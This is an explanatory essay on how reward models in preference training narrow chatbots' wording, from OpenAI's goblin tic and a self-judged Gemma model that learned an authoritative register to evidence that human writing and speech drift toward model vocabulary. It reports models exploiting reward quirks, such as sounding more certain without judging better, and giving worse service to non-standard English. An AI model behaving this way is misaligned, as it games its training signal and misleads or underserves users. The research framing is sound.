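The best-documented case of a reward changing a chat system's vocabulary is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026), which describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be checked. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look especially alarming, and OpenAI does not say how common the words had been before.

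The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response there as in the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy's instructions asked for "playful use of language", which explains some of the difference, but the part of them that OpenAI has published doesn't mention creatures.

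OpenAI then examined the rewards by comparing answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, as it favoured the answers with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This is a share of datasets, not of individual answers, and OpenAI doesn't report how large the difference in score was.

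OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions. A language model uses the same parameters for every personality, so training that makes a word more likely in one can make it more likely in all of them.

Reusing the model's answers probably made the habit stronger. Developers often train a new model to imitate good answers from an earlier one, and a search of the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 found many containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The search also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but most uses of "frog" were relevant to the answer.

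The invented word shows why such reuse is risky. Suppose a developer trains the next model on answers of which 36% contain the word, then applies the same reward with the same β. The KL penalty now measures distance from a model that already overuses the word. The new round again multiplies the word's odds by 55, so it appears in about 97% of answers, even though the penalty limited each round's drift from its own starting model in the same way.

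OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after GPT-5.4 launched. It also removed the reward and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

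The evidence that the Nerdy reward contributed to the habit is strong but incomplete. The audit found the preference directly, and the words spread as training went on. A second training run without the reward would have been a better test, but OpenAI reports none. OpenAI also does not say how it built the reward, so readers cannot tell whether any person liked the goblins. Annotators may have compared playful answers, or a language model may have graded them against a written description of the style. A grader looking for playfulness could have learned to treat a goblin as a sign of it, much as a reward model might treat "delve" as a sign of a competent answer.

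Goblins are also unusually easy to notice. A reader who sees one in an explanation of a software bug will probably remember it, as OpenAI's staff did. If a reward made "next tomorrow" disappear from replies to Nigerian customers, nobody would see an odd word to report. Developers would have to look for that kind of change by counting how often such forms appear before and after training.

### A narrower range of style

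Changes in single words are part of a more general reduction in variety. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) cites Kirk and colleagues (2024) as reporting that RLHF significantly reduces the diversity of a model's output.

Under the formula for the best policy, two wordings with the same score keep their starting proportions, however small β is. Variety falls when scores differ, and reward models rarely give two wordings exactly the same score. Practical training can reduce variety further. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real model often can't represent the best policy exactly. With a small β, training then tends towards whichever policy has a slightly higher reward, even if that policy has lost most of the starting model's variety.

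Reinhart and colleagues (2025) also found differences in grammar. They gave language models 500-word passages by people, had the models write the next 500 words, and measured 66 features of grammar and rhetoric. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises their finding that models tuned to follow instructions used present participial clauses, as in "She went out, leaving the door open", two to five times as often as people did. The tuned models used nominalisations, such as "improvement" for "improve", 1.5 to 2 times as often. Llama base models were closer to human writing than the tuned versions were.

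*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reached a similar result with different texts. A Llama 3.1 base model did best overall, and an old OpenAI base model also did very well. The paper suggests that the OpenAI model benefited from having no preference or instruction training, but it was also the last of the models whose training text contained nothing written by earlier models. Either difference could explain its advantage.

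Tuned models' own writing is also more predictable. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models on several collections of creative writing. The tuned version's continuations were significantly more predictable in 18 of 22 comparisons.

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that news writing by instruction-tuned models from 2025 had less varied grammar and vocabulary than news writing by older models or people. The newer models' sentences were longer but easier to parse. The two generations of models differ in size, training text and many other ways, so this result does not isolate the effect of preference training. The comparisons of base and tuned versions are better evidence, but they can't separate the effect of preference training from that of training on example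 answers.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) connect a reward more directly to a style. They trained a small Gemma model to argue about moral dilemmas from four classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, then judged every pair for the quality of the argument. These judgements supplied the reward, and the researchers tracked 101 features of the answers during training.

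The model learned a prescriptive *register*, meaning a style of language associated with a particular purpose. Its use of "must" and "should" increased by about one standard deviation between the first and second pass through the dilemmas. Longer answers accounted for much of this, but an increase of about a quarter of a standard deviation remained after adjusting for length. "Thus" became more common, while "because", "though" and "even if" became less common. In an early answer to one dilemma, the model explained why human dignity is unconditional, whereas in a later answer it stated what "we must" do to resolve the dilemma. "May" and "might" also increased, so the researchers call the new style decisive rather than dogmatic.

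Words like "must" were more strongly associated with higher reward than any other feature of the register. Half of the features that changed in every training run had a significant association with the reward, and 82% of those moved in the direction associated with higher reward. As a judge, the model was instructed to assess logic, rhetoric and response to opposing views, and nobody had told it to sound authoritative. Its verdicts on arguments written by people agreed with human ratings about as well as a much larger model's verdicts did.

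After training, the model's arguments sounded more certain, but its judgements did not improve. It changed its verdict less often when researchers reversed the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas (6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%), but its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

This experiment shows that a general request for quality can select a particular way of speaking. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one size of model, however, and ran each version of the experiment once. The model also judged itself, so the results are not evidence about human annotators' taste. Telling annotators to prefer "well-argued" answers might have a similar effect, but testing that would require human comparisons.

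In a study outside language, Shapira and colleagues had 120 pairs of base and aligned models predict people's decisions in games. In games with several rounds, where people bargain, bluff and retaliate, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The aligned models did better on single-round games, where people's choices are closer to textbook advice. The researchers suggest that preference training teaches a model what people approve of instead of what they do. Linguists make a similar distinction between prescribing and describing usage, but the study measured choices such as accepting an offer, so the results aren't evidence that models have learned prescriptive rules of English.

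### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

The simplest remedy is a stronger KL penalty, which restrains weak preferences, such as those about wording, far more than strong ones. Suppose annotators prefer replies with the correct delivery date 90 to 10, and the starting model gets the date right half the time. With β at 1, the date would be right in 90% of replies, while the word that annotators favour 55 to 45 would rise only from 1% to 1.2%. The penalty would also restrain useful weak preferences. If annotators preferred polite replies 55 to 45, the share of polite replies would rise only from 50% to 55%, compared with 98% at β = 0.05.

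Experiments on other tasks have found the same conflict. In *PrAg-PO*, a stronger penalty delayed the collapse of training on mathematics problems but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that the penalty preserves some variety if the base model is already capable, but lowers training accuracy. In language tasks, staying close to the starting model also means keeping its standard. If filters have already removed most Nigerian English from the training text, a strong penalty will keep phrases such as "next tomorrow" rare.

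A developer who knows which feature the reward overvalues can correct the reward. In the invented example, subtracting 0.20 points from every answer that contains the word would leave the word in 1% of answers. Removing a whole reward, as OpenAI did, is safer when the developer can do without it. Both methods require finding the fault first. Juzek and Ward's automatic comparison of base and tuned models is an easy way to look for overused words. It flagged 28 of 32 words that other researchers had identified, along with false alarms such as "radar", which was the subject of some of the abstracts. It would need adapting to find forms that training had made rarer.

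Correcting for a feature does not always control it. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues subtracted points from answers that were longer than others in the same group, which cancelled their judge's preference for length. The average answer still grew from 780 words to 1,078. When all eight answers to a prompt grow longer together, none is long relative to the others, so the penalty has no effect. A penalty based on a fixed target length would avoid this fault.

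Correcting the preference data addresses an earlier cause. Juzek and Ward suggest recruiting a more varied group of annotators or balancing the comparisons after collection. More varied annotators may cancel out one group's taste for a word, but pooling their judgements will still turn any remaining preference into a single score, and training can amplify that preference.

Filtering the example answers interrupts the cycle in which each model learns the previous one's habits, but a habit can return in the next round of training unless developers also fix the reward. A filter based on a list of words also needs someone to judge the exceptions. Most of the mentions of frogs in OpenAI's case were legitimate, and a filter that treated every unusual phrase as a tic could remove regional usage as well as the unwanted mentions of goblins.

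Other researchers change the training objective to reward variety. A common method adds a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability across answers. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites work by Eysenbach and Levine showing that the bonus is not enough once a policy has become confident in a poor solution, and notes that training several policies separately takes a lot of computation. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes conditioning a policy on different modes, or kinds of answer, to make its answers varied without lowering their quality.

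*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which a KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. Its alternative divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that the policy gives each kind of answer in proportion to its reward. This would stop the answer preferred by a narrow majority from displacing all others. But a policy that matches annotators' votes can still be far from how often people use a word. If a developer used the annotators' 55 and 45 as the two rewards, the invented word would appear in 55% of answers, more than the 36% under ordinary training.

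Diversity measures are also a poor way to tell whether a model preserves a language variety. A model that switched at random between "different to" and "different from" would score well on many of them, but few writers do that within a single letter. Most of the methods above come from work on reasoning or general answers, where diversity means having several good solutions. To preserve Nigerian English, a developer would need speakers of the variety to judge whether its forms appear together and in suitable settings.

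Instructions in the prompt are the quickest fix because they need no new training, but they leave the underlying habit in place, and it can reappear wherever the instruction is missing. OpenAI's instruction for Codex covered six named creatures and all other animals, which is a very broad rule to curb a few overused metaphors. However, people can read the rule and reject it, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it.

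## Measuring the effect on how people write and speak

A reward can make a chat system use a word far more often than people do. Some researchers believe that people then adopt the system's habits and pass them on to later systems. In USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, Morteza Dehghani, a professor of psychology and computer science, describes a cycle in which models' output becomes part of what people know and then returns as training data. The article reports on an opinion piece that drew on other people's studies and did not test this claim.

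Applied to reward models, the strong form of this claim is that the score changes the standard it was meant to measure. Annotators' preferences determine the score, the score influences the model's wording, and people copy that wording. The next annotators then prefer it because they have grown used to it. Each step needs its own evidence:

1. Preference training makes a model use some wording more than people do. Showing this takes the same model with and without that training.
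2. The wording spreads through the text that people read. Counts from before and after a model's release can show this.
3. People use the wording when no model is helping them. This takes speech or unassisted writing, and an estimate of what people would have said anyway.
4. Later annotators prefer the wording, or later training text contains more of it, and the next model favours it more. This takes comparisons repeated over several years.

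A word can also return to models' output without any change in how people use it, as "goblin" did when OpenAI trained new models on older models' answers.

### Performative prediction

In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues gave a formal account of predictions that alter what they predict, which they called *performative prediction*. A forecast of heavy traffic on one road, for example, can send drivers to another. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest loss on a fixed set of data. In performative prediction the data depend on the model, so D(θ) stands for the data that arise once people have used a model with parameters θ. Retraining on new data stops changing the model when it reaches a θ* for which:

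θ* = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ*)

Such a model is *performatively stable*, meaning that it fits the data it helped to create as well as any model could. A different model might still have a lower loss on the data that it would help to create. Under certain conditions on the loss, repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the data respond only weakly to changes in the model.

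A stable reward model could therefore agree with annotators as often as possible while repeating a taste they acquired from earlier scores. In the earlier example, 55% of annotators prefer an invented word, and training raises its use from 1% of answers to 36%. If familiarity increases the preference to 60%, a new reward model that fits the choices exactly, used with the same starting model and KL penalty, will raise the word's use to about 97% of answers. If people tire of the word and the preference falls to 45%, the new policy will hardly ever use it. Both new reward models would pass a test on held-out comparisons.

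### Vocabulary in scientific papers

The largest counts of changed wording come from science. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 15 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. It estimates that language models processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024, and up to 40% in some groups of papers.

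*Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), an earlier version of the study, extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 in a straight line to 2024 and compared this forecast with the real figure. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected. During the Covid pandemic, nearly all the words with unusual increases concerned subject matter, such as "respiratory". In 2024 nearly all were style words, two-thirds of them verbs, so a new research topic is unlikely to have caused the increases.

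Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, turned this minimum into an estimate. They start from a simple mixture:

q = (1 − s) × h + s × m

Here q is the share of papers that contain a word, s is the share whose authors used a language model, and h and m are the word's rates in papers written without and with one. Nobody knows m, but it cannot exceed 1, so s must be at least (q − h) / (1 − h). In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts. Using the forecast of 33% as h gives a minimum of 25% for s. When the researchers count papers containing any of a large set of such words, m approaches 1 and the minimum approaches the true share.

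By this method, 89% of the full papers from December 2025 showed signs of a model's help somewhere in the text. In random passages of 255 words, the figure was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods. For 2025 as a whole, it was 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for papers from other countries. Before 2023, authors from these other countries used the marker words much less than authors from mainly English-speaking ones, but by 2025 they used them almost as often. Published scientific English has therefore become more uniform across countries, at least in its use of these words.

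The study provides much less evidence about people's own habits, because a scientist who picked up "potential" from reading and used it unaided would count as a language model user. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that people may copy or avoid such words, but they expect both effects to be smaller and slower than those of direct editing. Surveys support this expectation, including one in which over 70% of respondents used language models for writing help in mid-2025. The 89% figure is therefore good evidence that models' wording reaches readers and future training data, but not that people have adopted it themselves. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) takes the same approach to Korean.

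### Spoken English

Unscripted speech is a better test because speakers can't paste in a model's sentence. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed about 825,000 podcast episodes for a later version of *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), extended to April 2026. They used software to remove monologues and anything that sounded scripted.

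The estimate of how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT comes from a *synthetic control*, a weighted combination of other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. The words and weights are chosen so that the combination's past usage follows that of "delve". The table compares the share of episodes containing "delve" with this control.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | After the later decline |
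|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The rise is clearest in science and technology (p = 0.010) and less certain in education (p = 0.06). Sports podcasts showed a slight fall over the same months.

Other words rose along with "delve". Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their controls, 13 of them clearly so, and only two clearly fell. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed high after "delve" had declined. The researchers also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released in each of 28 earlier months, and found no comparable rise. This is fairly strong evidence that the increase was not just the continuation of an existing fashion.

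A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found a weaker pattern. It compared equal numbers of episodes of 17 podcasts from before and after 2022, about 22 million words in all. Use of the 20 tracked words rose by a weighted average of about 23%, while use of their synonyms barely changed. However, that average seems to be based on raw counts, and the later sample was about 6% larger. The paper's rates per million words give a rise of about 16%, which is still unlikely to be chance.

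The results for individual words were less consistent. Use of "surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, but use of "realm" and "crucial" fell significantly. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to the estimate from the larger study, but with only about 80 uses the increase could have been chance. "Align" rose too, perhaps because guests on technology podcasts now talk about aligning AI. Anderson and colleagues point out that some of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and that their design does not estimate what would have happened without it.

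Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When participants described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17%. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures without the chatbot, and the figures were still 58% and 23%. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

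The synonym each person saw was randomly assigned, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. The effect is about as large as researchers find between human conversation partners. But the experiment lasted one session and used ordinary words that people already knew. Saying "mug" for a few minutes is a much smaller change than adopting a new style, so the experiment supports the podcast results mainly by showing that such influence is possible.

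### Separating the reward from other causes

Most studies of how people write and speak count the words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, regardless of why it uses them, so they can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) makes the comparison most relevant to preference training. People wrote argumentative essays with a base model (GPT-3), a version trained on human feedback (InstructGPT), or no model. Using InstructGPT made different people's essays significantly more alike and less varied in vocabulary and content, but using GPT-3 did not, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the loss of diversity. InstructGPT was also trained on example answers, so the result reflects everything OpenAI did after pretraining, including but not limited to the reward model.

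The same experiment counts against the idea that people absorb a model's style. The loss of variety came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed, and the parts people wrote themselves were unaffected. Habits might take longer than one essay to change, but anyone who cites the study as evidence for the whole feedback cycle should mention this result.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) address more directly whose standard a text follows. They studied Indian and American writers and found that AI suggestions moved writing towards Western styles and diminished its cultural nuances. The direction of this change doesn't show its source, because either the training text or the annotators' instructions could favour Western English.

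| Study | Does it separate AI from ordinary fashion? | Does it separate preference training from pretraining? |
|---|---|---|
| Holzwarth and colleagues, papers | Partly, by extending earlier trends | No |
| Yakura and colleagues, podcasts | Largely, with control words and earlier dates | No |
| Yakura and colleagues, experiment | Yes, by random choice of words | No, because the researchers chose the words |
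| Anderson and colleagues, podcasts | Only partly, by comparison with synonyms | No |
| Padmakumar and He, essays | Yes, by comparison with unassisted writing | Partly, because other tuning also differed |

None of these studies followed annotators, so the last step of the strong claim remains untested. Researchers could test it directly by training two versions of one base model that differ only in their preference comparisons. They would randomly assign writers to a version, collect their unassisted writing several months later, and then ask them to compare answers, as annotators do. If each group preferred the habits of the version it had used, that would be evidence that the score had created the preference.

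### Pressure through unequal service

People may also change their English because a system works better with one variety than another. Fleisig and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten varieties of English and asked native speakers to rate the replies.

Replies to non-standard varieties dropped most of the writer's dialect features and were of lower quality. According to Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, these replies were 10% worse for comprehension, 16% worse for stereotyping, 22% worse for demeaning content and 12% worse for condescension. Ugwuanyi cites slightly different figures from the same study, with 9% for comprehension, 19% for stereotyping and 25% for demeaning content.

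These figures describe two models that OpenAI has since replaced. Tests published in 2026 still found unequal treatment, such as lower accuracy on reasoning problems that Yang rewrote in AAL. Those tests did not repeat the ten-variety comparison, so they can't show whether the gap in ordinary conversation has narrowed.

Asking a model for a variety of English by name doesn't always work. Ugwuanyi describes an experiment by Maria Kuteeva, who asked ChatGPT-4 to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. The result exaggerated the variety's features and borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin, a different language. The linguist Christian Mair reports that even when users request British English, the output often drifts back to American.

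Smith and colleagues argue that users who notice worse service have a reason to switch to the standard variety, a practice they call "digital code switching". They compare it to the way Black students in American classrooms feel compelled to adopt standard English. People also tend to trust automated systems too much, so a user might take the system's default as evidence of what is correct.

The term *standard AI-generated language ideology* describes a pattern in which AI systems make certain varieties, particularly standard American English, the normal and appropriate way to write and treat others as deviant or risky. The older standard language ideology worked through schools and the media, whereas this one also works through the quality of the service that AI systems provide. Moving control of these systems to national governments might not end it, because a state that builds its own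 model can reduce the dominance of English and still favour one variety of its own languages.

People can adopt the standard wording this way without liking it or copying it unconsciously. A customer in Lagos who learns that "the day after tomorrow" gets a better answer will use it for practical reasons, and a developer who later collects customers' messages will find less Nigerian English in them. But this is still a prediction. Smith and colleagues cite evidence of worse service and of code-switching between people, and call for research on whether the two combine in this way. A developer could find out by giving some dialect speakers a system that serves their variety equally well, then comparing their messages over several months with those of dialect speakers who don't have it.

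### When writers choose to conform

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, use mathematics to study when a shared system makes a population's writing more alike. They describe each writer's style as a set of probabilities for using different forms. At every step, the writer moves part of the way towards a target:

target = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × the system's style

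The number λ, from 0 to 1, measures how strongly the writer conforms. Suppose a writer in Lagos would naturally choose "next tomorrow" 80% of the time and a writer in Toronto never would. Both have a λ of 0.5, and the system never uses the phrase at first. The table shows where their usage ends up in the paper's three cases.

| System | Lagos writer | Toronto writer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (natural usage) | 80% | 0% | 80 points |
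| Shared, never retrained | 40% | 0% | 40 points |
| Shared, retrained equally on both writers' text | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Personal, retrained two-thirds on its own user's text and one-third on the average of both | 70% | 10% | 60 points |

Retraining a shared system moves the common norm but leaves the gap unchanged if everyone conforms equally. When writers in the paper's simulations had different values of λ, retraining reduced variety further. Personal systems preserve more of the difference because each one partly learns its own user's habits.

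These results complicate the strong claim. The retrained system learns the two writers' usage faithfully, so it eventually stops avoiding "next tomorrow" and uses it 40% of the time, the average of their natural rates. If a developer applied a reward that penalised the phrase after each round of retraining, the system's rate would stay lower. The paper does not model that step, which is the most important one for reward models.

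The paper then asks how much writers would choose to conform. Each writer gains b from closeness to the shared norm, which readers find clear, pays c for departing from a preferred style, and gains θ from being different from other writers. If these values are the same for everyone and b is more than twice θ, the results are:

each writer's own choice: λ = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

the best choice for the group: λ = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c)

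One writer's distinctive style also makes everyone else's more distinctive. Writers ignore this benefit, but the group's formula includes it by subtracting θ twice. With b = 3 and c = θ = 1, writers choose λ = 0.67, although λ = 0.50 would be better for the group.

The *price of monoculture* is the variety under the group's best choice divided by the variety that writers actually produce. In this example it is 2.25. If nobody values distinctiveness, so that θ is zero, the ratio is 1 and a shared norm simply helps. That assumption may be nearly true for delivery notices, but much less so for fiction. If b is between θ and 2θ, every writer conforms to some extent even though the group would be better off if none did.

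Nobody has measured b, c or θ for real writers, so the price is useful for reasoning about the problem but is not an estimate of harm. The main results also assume that writers depart from the norm in unrelated directions. But speakers of one variety depart from it in similar ways, so the benefit of a Nigerian writer's distinctiveness to other Nigerian writers could differ considerably from the value these formulas give.

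### Change, clarity and avoidance

New words spread through print, broadcasting and fashion long before chat systems existed. Anderson and colleagues think models may merely amplify words that were already becoming more common. The podcast analysis by Yakura and colleagues makes it less likely that this fully explains the rise of the words ChatGPT favours most. Their results also suggest that ChatGPT's influence is limited, since the words it avoids did not become rarer in speech.

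Uniform language has benefits. Smith and colleagues report the traditional argument that a standard helps people understand one another and makes administration and education easier. They reply that these benefits were never evenly shared and that AI could translate between varieties instead. For scientists who write in a second language, models can remove a barrier to publication. The convergence that Holzwarth and colleagues measured may partly reflect this benefit.

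The earlier version of the PubMed study suggests that native speakers may be better at noticing and deleting a model's unnatural words. If so, second-language writers run a greater risk of leaving "delve" in a text and having a reader think a machine wrote it, even if both groups used the same system equally often.

The best evidence that people don't simply absorb what they read is that they avoid some of the words. In PubMed abstracts, "delve" fell from about 22 uses per million words in 2024 to about 15 in the first quarter of 2025. That fall is partly due to changes in the models, since later GPT versions used the word less than people do. But podcast speakers also came to use it less than the control predicts they would have without ChatGPT. Their reaction stopped the word's rise, but it also made an ordinary word less usable, including for people who had always said it.

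According to Ugwuanyi, Mair thinks English is becoming both more uniform and more varied, which he calls the "standardisation paradox". Developers and users still expect standard English, but models also learn from Reddit posts, video transcripts and other text in many varieties of English, and annotators in the Global South bring their own usage to the work. Ugwuanyi doubts that this exposure gives those varieties more legitimacy.

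So far, there is better evidence for uniformity than for variety. A model trained on many varieties of English can still write mostly in one, so more varied training text doesn't necessarily give readers more varied English. Mair could still be right about people, who may use a shared formal English for journal articles and more of their own variety elsewhere. Testing that would require counting regional forms in private messages and local speech, which studies of abstracts and popular podcasts don't cover.
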